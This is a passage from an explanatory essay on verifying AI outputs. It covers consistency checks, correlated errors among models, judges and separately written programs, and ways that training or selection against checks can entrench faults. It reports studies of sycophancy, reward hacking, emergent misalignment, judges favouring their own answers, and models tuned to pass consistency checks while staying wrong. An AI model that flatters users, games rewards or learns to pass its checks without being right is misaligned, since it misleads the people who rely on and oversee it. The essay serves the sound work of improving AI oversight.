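Paleka and colleagues found the opposite pattern among forecasters, with the more consistent ones tending to be more accurate. The two results are compatible because forecasts that break the rules of probability must contain an error, whereas a model's approval of its own work may be mistaken. Mancoridis and Hitzig's study does show that the more self-consistent of two models isn't necessarily the safer one.

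### Checks that can catch a repeated error

Related questions expose a repeated error only if the model's other answers are inconsistent with it. Suppose a model always says that a bridge opened in 1893, when it opened in 1903. If a tester asks how old the bridge was in 1950, the model may subtract and say 57, which is consistent with its first answer. The tester finds a contradiction only if the model gives a different age, such as the correct one, 47.

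A tester who knows something about the bridge can catch a wrong date even if the model never contradicts itself. If the steelworks that supplied the bridge was founded in 1901, the bridge can't have opened in 1893, the date the model keeps giving. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's addition test for programs needed one known answer because a program can also be consistently wrong. Outside evidence can be a recalculation for an arithmetic answer, a test run for code, or a biopsy for a diagnosis.

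Ganesh and colleagues likewise recommend checking persistent errors against external knowledge. They gave the models passages from Wikipedia for two sets of questions built from Wikipedia. More answers were reliably right, but some persistent errors became unstable answers, because a small change in wording could make the search return a different passage. This still helps a checker, since asking again can expose an unstable answer. Outside sources can also contain the mistake that misled the model; for example, a web search about a popular myth may return pages that repeat it.

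Another model can provide some outside evidence. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's internal activity to their classifier, it detected consistent errors better in every test, though the improvement depends on the two models making different mistakes.

None of this helps much with a forecast, because the outside evidence that would settle it doesn't exist yet.

### How common repeated errors are in current models

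Researchers could measure how often the newest models repeat their errors by asking each model 10,000 questions with known answers, 20 times each, in fresh sessions and several wordings. The questions should include obscure facts, common misconceptions, calculations and medical cases, with separate results for each, since Ganesh and colleagues found large differences between tests. People would have to review the answer key carefully, because if a model gives the same "wrong" answer 20 times, the key may be wrong.

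The researchers should report how often the model repeated each wrong answer instead of dividing errors into consistent and inconsistent ones. They should also report how often the model was wrong when all 20 answers agreed, which is what a user needs to know. Suppose a model gets 9,500 questions right and 500 wrong, and all 20 answers agree on 9,000 of the right ones. If they also agree on 200 of the wrong ones, 2.2% of the unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. If they agree on only 25 of the wrong ones, the figure is about 0.3%. Unanimous agreement therefore cuts the risk of error by a little more than half in the first case and by more than 90% in the second.

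With 500 wrong answers, the researchers could estimate the share that repeat to within about 4.4 percentage points. They should also run each model with its reasoning on and off, as Althoubi did. This may require help from the companies. Althoubi cites a researcher who tried it with a commercially hosted model and found that the provider accepted the setting but ignored it.

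## Whether a second checker is independent

A model that has learned a wrong answer may repeat it every time, but another model may have learned the right one. Agreement between the two is reassuring only if they seldom make the same mistake.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Knowledge Search over Verifiable Reasoning*, used agreement between AI models to build a scientific encyclopedia with about 200,000 entries. An AI agent wrote about three million questions, and at least two models from different providers answered each one. If the final answers differed, the system discarded the question. They call agreement an "objective filter" and argue that it is "statistically improbable" for separate models to follow different flawed lines of reasoning to the same correct answer. But the filter keeps errors out of the encyclopedia only if the models are also unlikely to reach the same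 wrong answer.

The chance that two wrong answers match depends on the type of question. In a sample of graduate-level physics questions, Li and colleagues' models were right about half the time. Suppose two such models make their errors independently. Both will be right on 25% of the questions and both wrong on another 25%. If the questions ask for a number and two wrong answers match only 4% of the time, about 4% of the answers the models agree on will be wrong. If the questions are multiple choice and wrong answers match 60% of the time, that share rises to 37.5%.

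### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of a model's errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss only 1%. In general, if each checker misses a share q of the errors and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term is the share expected by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. At r = 1 the two terms add up to q, so the second checker catches nothing new. For q = 10%, the results are as follows:

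| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Two checkers can have correlated misses even if they share no training or methods, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 errors are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other 100 are hard and each checker misses 55%. Each checker misses 10% overall, and both will miss about 2 of the easy errors and 30 of the hard ones, or 3.25% of the total, a correlation of 0.25.

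A weak second checker whose misses are independent of the first checker's can be as useful as a strong one whose misses are correlated with them. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, adding a second that independently misses half of all errors leaves 5% missed by both. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 5.5%.

### Programs that fail together

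Software engineers argued about this decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. Some supporters also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random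 inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them too.

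Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

The count of 1,255 probably overstates how often a comparison would have missed a failure. Each program produced 241 results per input, and Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even if the programs got different results wrong, which a comparison would still have flagged. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than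 the theory predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They had 23 models from several companies each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

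Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, but a much smaller circle can cover the points if they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents, although none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the 200 tests failed on the new inputs.

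Voting still helped by removing unusual mistakes, though it did little about the common one. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of this improvement was due to one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, while the rest averaged about 416 failures each.

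### Language models that fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On average, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if models picked wrong options at random.

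More accurate models made more similar errors. On Helm, if two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers match about 13.5 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company adds only about two points. Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public explanation.

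Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would have:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a near-tie from a confident choice.

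Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to one another, as measured by CAPA. Models also tended to give higher grades to models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% vs. 41%). All nine judges showed this tendency after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, but the study doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher grades.

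### Newer models as judges

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each judge chose the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, which has reference answers. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At 92% accuracy, the formula above implies that two judges are both wrong on about 4.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

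To express how much evidence a panel provides, Hossain and colleagues convert n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three judges with r = 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. An earlier study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

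Using models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. On RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A panel of six leading and five small models was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

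Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of the 0.56. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that picks the better response is counted as wrong. If 4% of the references were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would still have apparent errors with a correlation of about 0.4. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels had little effect on their estimates for the small models, but those models make so many real errors that a few bad labels hardly matter. Someone should recheck the pairs that all the leading judges got "wrong".

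Other results differ by task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often did not select that answer.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports little overlap between the errors GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made when checking research reports and coding work. GPT-5.4 was often too strict about code, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The average overlap was 16% for research and 21% for coding. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, these figures are hard to interpret without the error rates.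 Two independent checkers would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong on 10% of items, and by about 18% if each were wrong on 30%.

### Dependencies inside the checking process

Two checks can also depend on each other because of how a tester sets them up. This often happens when the tested model writes the related questions. Suppose a tester asks how many times a committee that meets biennially will meet in ten years. The right answer is five, but the model interprets "biennially" as twice a year and answers 20. If the tester has the model reword the question, it may write "A committee meets twice a year. How many times does it meet in ten years?" Even a perfect second model will answer 20 to that question, so the check will pass even though the original answer is wrong.

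Knight and Leveson describe a similar weakness in an earlier software experiment, where the programmers worked from specifications in three languages but the same person had written all three. In Li and colleagues' encyclopedia, one agent writes all the questions, so the models that answer them may share its false assumptions. A separate model first screens the questions and removes about 5% of them, but it may miss some of the same errors.

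Otherwise independent checks can also share errors if the same program compares their answers. If one program decides whether "1/2" and "0.5" match, a fault in that program affects every comparison. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic checker that graded eight answers to each maths question. Its mistakes on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight grades gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was high for fractions and square roots, which the checker had to interpret, and close to zero for formatting differences such as a degree sign.

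Two models may also rely on the same outside material. If both search the web and find the same mistaken article, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the article alone. Similarly, AI agents that analyse the same hospital records all lack any information missing from those records.

Finally, a checker may see the answer it is supposed to check. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

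A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but the model keeps the beliefs that led to the mistake. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts the model had written. It did not do significantly better in a fresh session than in the original one. However, only the reviewer in the original session could see the request, so the comparison isn't clean.

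### What a checker shares with the model

A second check gives more independent evidence if it has fewer possible sources of error in common with the first. Suppose a model reads a child's weight from a scanned chart as 19 kg instead of 14 kg, and calculates a dose of medicine from it. The table lists five possible checks, starting with the one that shares most with the original answer:

| Second check | What it shares with the first | How the error could survive |
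|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same model | The model, the prompt and the scan | The model misreads the digit again |
| The same model with another prompt | The model and the scan | The model misreads the digit despite the new wording |
| Another developer's model | The scan, and probably much of the training data | The digit is smudged and looks like a 9 to both models |
| Code that recalculates the dose | The weight that the first model entered | The code calculates the right dose for a 19 kg child |
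| Weighing the child again | Only the idea that the dose depends on weight | The scale is faulty |

The evidence for the first three rows is reasonably good. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model, so ten runs are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Changing the prompt may add little, since Hossain and colleagues found that on RewardBench, judges prompted in different styles made errors as similar as those of judges prompted in the same style.

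A second check usually adds more when it comes from another developer's model than when the same model does it again. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested groups of three and five programs that vote on the output. The groups achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement they would have had if the programs failed independently, but less than 30% when one model had written every program in the group. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

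Song's result doesn't prove that the difference between the models caused the gain, because the pair didn't find significantly more than the strongest outside model did in two reviews. The other company's model may be a better reviewer. The study is also a single-author preprint, and many of its records of Claude's reviews don't include the model's original output.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested 13 pairs of small models on MMLU, a general exam. In each pair, the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first. The second model's agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking the first model repeatedly did, and this held for every pair. But a more accurate model would probably help even if its errors were strongly correlated with the first model's, so the result doesn't show that the second model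 was an independent checker.

Running code or taking a new measurement can catch errors that every model makes, but only in what the code or measurement tests. In the example, recalculating the dose would catch an arithmetic mistake but not the misread weight, which weighing the child again would catch.

### How to tell whether a checker is independent enough

A tester can measure independence by giving the second checker the errors that the first one missed. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 wrong prescriptions that its model actually wrote, and the first checker misses 100 of them. If the second checker catches 90% of all wrong prescriptions and its misses are independent of the first checker's, it should catch about 90 of these 100. If it catches only 45, the correlation between the two checkers' misses is about 0.5. With 100 prescriptions, the margin of error for the second checker's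 catch rate is six to ten percentage points.

The hospital should also run both checkers on correct prescriptions to count false alarms. The wrong prescriptions should come from normal use, since errors planted on purpose may be easier to notice. People have to confirm independently that these prescriptions are wrong. If the hospital relied on the first checker to find them, the sample would leave out the errors that checker misses, which are the ones the hospital needs for testing the second checker.

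Whether the second checker is independent enough depends on how many errors the hospital can accept. If the model writes 100,000 prescriptions and 5% are wrong, the first checker lets 500 errors through. An independent second checker would reduce this to 50, and one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's would reduce it to 275. The hospital might accept 275 errors in prescriptions that a pharmacist will review anyway, but not in ones that go straight to patients.

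An average correlation can also hide how much a checker helps when its votes could change the result. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that testers should look at those cases. If five models split 3–2, a logic solver with two votes could reverse the decision, but if they agree 5–0, it could not. A solver that is right on the unanimous cases and wrong on the close ones would look useful on average and still make the decisions worse. The tester should therefore count how many final decisions the extra checker corrects and how many it makes wrong.

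In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure. The tester would have to start again with each new version of either program.

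## What happens when models are tuned to pass

A hospital that has measured how many wrong prescriptions its checkers catch has to measure again whenever the developer changes the model, especially if the developer used the same checks to improve it. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers on a test. A consistency check catches the 60 on which the model contradicts itself and misses the 40 it repeats under every variation. The developer then trains the model until it no longer contradicts itself. If half of the 60 unstable answers become consistently right and half consistently wrong, the model's errors fall from 100 to 70, but the check misses all 70. Someone who trusts every answer that passes will now accept 70 wrong answers instead of 40.

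A developer can also get this result without training the model, by telling it in the prompt to be consistent or by generating several answers and keeping one that passes.

### Scoring several answers together

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent. They start with failures that no single answer reveals. A *sycophantic* model, for instance, shifts its answers towards the user's opinion. It may praise an essay when the user claims to love it and criticise the same essay when the user claims to hate it. Either review could look reasonable by itself, so a trainer who grades one answer at a time may reward both.

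Pres and colleagues therefore add a score for groups of answers. If x₁, x₂, … are related inputs and y₁, y₂, … are the model's answers, the score φ is 0 when the answers fit together as they should and −1 when they don't:

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂, …) → S(y₁, y₂, …)] − 1

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. R and S correspond to P and Q in Fluri and colleagues' rule. For sycophancy, R holds if two prompts contain the same request but reveal different user opinions, and S holds if the two answers mean the same.

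In one version of the method, training looks for the model settings θ that maximise

L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

Here L is the ordinary training score, which rewards good answers one at a time. E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency counts. If the model gives both users the same verdict on 70% of the essays, E[φ] is −0.3.

The same approach could make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, which would also help people who want to read that reasoning. If a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's income as the reason, a trainer can raise the income in the application and penalise the model if its decision doesn't change in the way its explanation implies.

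One practical objection to Pres and colleagues' method is that it only moves the difficulty, because somebody now has to write the rules and the related questions. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is true of the essay reviews, but relying on such judgements makes false alarms more harmful. Over a third of the violations Cho and colleagues inspected were false alarms, and a trainer who used such flags unfiltered would penalise the model for answers that may be right.

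Another objection is that a model could avoid contradictions by giving cautious, empty answers. Pres and colleagues agree, so they either keep L in the formula or limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. They also concede that consistency could make a model too rigid for tasks where context should change the answer, and that nobody yet knows when this happens. They think a model that explains itself consistently may be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work.

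### Why consistency doesn't determine the truth

A model that responds to every essay with "It has strengths and weaknesses" has a perfect consistency score. The same is true of any constant answer on any check that requires the answer to stay the same. Some checks that require answers to differ are also easy to pass. Besides the rule for opposites, a forecast of 50% for everything satisfies the rule of *expected evidence*, which works out the chance of A from another event, B:

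P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and a match has a 50% chance of being cancelled if it rains and a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance of cancellation is then 15% + 7% = 22%. If every probability is given as 50%, including the overall chance, the sum is 25% + 25% = 50%, which matches the overall chance given.

The constant forecast breaks other consistency rules, but no number of such rules can determine which forecast is true. The rules hold in every possible future, so a forecaster who fully describes one possible future will obey them all, even if that future never happens. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

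In Pres and colleagues' formula, the ordinary score L has to steer the model towards the right set of consistent answers. That works where trainers know some of the answers. If they know that a bridge opened in 1903 and train the model to say so, a consistent model must also get the bridge's age in 1950 right. Where the known answers imply nothing about a question, consistency can't supply the answer.

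### Searching for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without known answers. They left the model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a probability. They assumed that truth obeys consistency rules that few other features in a model obey, so a probe trained to be consistent should find it. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, works as follows:

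1. Take a yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Feed both versions to the model and record its internal activity.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Have the probe give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and adjust it to make the following *loss* as small as possible:

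(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so by itself it would allow the probe to answer 50% every time. The second term adds a penalty of 0.25 for that answer and is zero only if the probe is certain that one version is false.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions in the prompt. This reduced one model's accuracy (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to find information that the model's own answers no longer reflected.

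Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is just as small for features that have nothing to do with truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

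This is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe only counts words. A second proof starts from any probe and replaces both probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any chosen questions. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, this leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe can give any pattern of answers and have the same loss as the original.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to DeepMind's Chinchilla model and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many of the 50 training runs, the probe instead identified the added word every time.

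Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice. The probes then learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A tester who used such a probe to check whether a model was flattering Alice might just get her opinion back. A model tuned to follow instructions was harder to distract, and they had to repeat Alice's view several times to get a similarly clear result.

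The consistency rule may not explain the original success. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that a standard statistical method, which looks for the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, was 97% to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search in Burns and colleagues' own experiments. Contrast-consistent search may have worked because truth happened to be prominent in those questions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

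### Whether one check improves another

Developers can only train on a limited list of rules, so consistency training is much more useful if it also improves consistency on rules outside the list. Fluri and colleagues tested whether it does in 2023 by changing the prompt, as an easier substitute for training. They told GPT-4 that it was taking a consistency test and instructed it to first write down the opposite question, then make sure its two answers added up to 100%.

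They ran the experiment with the randomness of the model's answers turned off and again at a moderate setting. The table shows the share of strong violations before and after the change:

| Rule | Sets of questions | Randomness off | Moderate randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 175 | 10.9% → 2.9% | 8.6% → 4.6% |
| Rewording | 104 | 12.5% → 17.3% | 14.4% → 9.6% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 58.8% → 68.6% | 74.5% → 62.7% |

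With randomness off, the prompt reduced violations of the targeted rule but seemed to increase violations of the other two. Each increase was a net change of only five sets of questions. Even if all the changes had been in the same direction, a shift of five would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With moderate randomness, both of those rules improved instead. Fluri and colleagues call their result a "small bit of evidence" that improving one check needn't improve consistency in general, but the evidence is weaker than even that description suggests. Another prompt, aimed at rewording, didn't reduce GPT-4's violations of that rule.

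The fall in violations for opposites is too large to be due to chance, but the check is now less informative because the model considered both questions each time and made its answers consistent. A pass shows that the model followed the instruction, which it could do just as well with a bad forecast.

### Repairing forecasts with a bettor's arithmetic

Paleka and colleagues built *ArbitrageForecaster*, a system that repairs a model's forecasts without retraining it. Given a question, the system writes one or more related questions and asks the model each one separately, including the original. It then finds the consistent probabilities that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the probability for the original question.

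For opposites, the system takes a kind of average. Suppose the model gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing. The first answer implies odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and the second implies 1 to 1. The system multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, which gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of passing.

This doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive rewordings of a question. The system combines the first answer with the second to return about 55% for the first wording, and the second with the third to return about 65% for the second. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the system again to its own output, up to four times. Doing this with all ten of their rules would have cost about $2,500 per question even with a small model, so they tested only a few.

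The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini on questions based on news articles, after four rounds of repair. The third column is the average guaranteed profit on the rules not used for the repair, calculated from their published results for each rule. Without repair, the model's Brier score was 0.185.

| Rule used for the repair | Violations of that rule | Average profit on the other rules | Brier score after repair |
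|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 43% → 9% | 0.029 → 0.051 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 27% → 3% | 0.032 → 0.028 | 0.175 |
| Opposites and rewording | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 → 0.039 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.031 → 0.018 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced violations of the rule it used but had mixed effects on accuracy and the other rules. Repairing forecasts with the rule for opposites made them about 9% worse by Brier score, perhaps because the model is worse at questions containing "not" and the repair mixes those forecasts with better ones. It also raised violations of the rule for A, B and both together from 20% to 65%, but lowered violations of the rule for events that imply one another from 10% to 3%. Using the rule for rewording or the rule for expected evidence improved accuracy by 5% to 6%, probably because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their random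 errors.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor performance on other rules reliably improved. That is fair for four repairs to one small model, but training could have a different effect. Yuan and colleagues trained on real outcomes as well as consistency, and improved both.

### When training entrenches a fault

Consistency training can reduce sycophancy if the model already behaves well without pressure from the user. Trainers write a neutral version of each question and a leading version that pushes towards a particular answer. They then train the model to answer the leading version as it answered the neutral one. In activation consistency training, a 2025 variant by Irpan and colleagues, trainers match the model's internal activity on the two versions instead of its answers.

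But if the neutral answer is already bad, the same training can spread the bad behavior. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they had deliberately given bad behaviors. For sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which a user states the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirms it. In the test, the user was wrong, and they counted a model as sycophantic if it agreed.

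The other habits were reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad advice) and relying on misleading clues in restaurant reviews. Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training to seven open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The last two columns show the average change, in percentage points, from matching internal activity and from matching answers.

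| Habit | Runs in which it became less common | Matching activity | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading clues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle habits and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. A smaller and a larger model's answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training in the opening example also corrected half of the unstable errors but none of the repeated ones.

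The sycophancy result applies mainly to base models. In the Llama models that Africa and Mani compared, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the versions tuned to follow instructions. Africa and Mani attribute the better results of Irpan and colleagues to starting with normally trained models, whose neutral answers were mostly not sycophantic.

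Consistency may also explain less of the improvement than it appears to in the table. As a control, Africa and Mani retrained each model on a single answer it had given to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of these runs, so retraining alone may explain part of the effect. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points in the control, but rose by 4.2 points when the model trained on its most confident answers and by 7.8 when it trained on answers it had revised.

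The study has weaknesses. The habits are artificial, language models judged many of the results, and the effects varied widely between runs. The reported total is 602 runs, but the counts for the four habits add up to 682. Still, only a quarter of the runs reduced sycophancy, which would be very unlikely if the training had no effect on it.

Selecting among a model's answers can make a fault more common even without training. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and a scoring program always scores those higher. If a developer generates two answers and keeps the one with the higher score, 51% of the selected answers will be sycophantic. With eight answers, 94% will be. If the program always scores honest answers higher, the share falls to 9% with two answers. Africa and Mani proved that whether selection makes a fault more or less common depends on whether higher-scoring answers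 are more or less likely to show it. In most of their experiments, the scores had little connection with the fault, so generating more answers offered little protection.

### Keeping some checks hidden

If training on a check can ruin it, one remedy is to train on some checks and keep others secret for testing. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing rules at random for each question, or having a second model write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Both make it harder for the forecaster to learn a fixed list of checks.

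The results for *ArbitrageForecaster* give this idea some support. Consistency on the rule used for the repair improved in all four cases, but accuracy improved in only two. Average consistency on the other rules improved in the two cases where accuracy improved and got worse in the two where accuracy got worse. A tester who didn't know the outcomes could therefore have used those other rules to tell which repairs improved accuracy. This is weak evidence, because four matches would occur by chance one time in sixteen, and the repairs share a model and some rules.

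Hidden checks need to be different enough from the visible ones. If a model gives the same answer to rewordings 1 and 2, and to 2 and 3, a hidden comparison of 1 and 3 adds nothing, because those answers must also match. New questions under an old rule can show whether a model has memorised the training questions, but a tester needs new rules to see whether it has learned more than the old ones.

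A secret check also loses value each time a developer uses its results to choose a model. Suppose a company builds 20 versions that all break a hidden rule on 20% of question sets, and tests each version on 200 sets. The best version will typically break the rule on only about 15% of them, by luck. If the company releases that version and advertises the 15% figure, the rate will return to about 20% on new questions. An outside tester could prevent this by reporting only on the final version and writing new checks for the next one.

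Even if consistency tests are kept completely secret, they can't expose a model that is wrong in a fully consistent way. The tester should therefore include questions with known answers, and tests of behaviour other than consistency. Africa and Mani, for example, tested whether models comply with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. A tester looking only at consistency would have missed this change.

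Researchers could test whether hidden checks work by training 20 versions of a model, each on a different random half of a list of consistency rules, with the other half hidden. They would then give every version new questions with known answers and apply both halves of the list, with thresholds set so that each half flags 10% of right answers. Suppose each half flagged 40% of wrong answers before training. If the rules used in training now flag 15% and the hidden rules still flag 40%, hiding rules keeps them useful as checks. If both have fallen to 15%, the model may have learned to give wrong answers that are consistent with one another.

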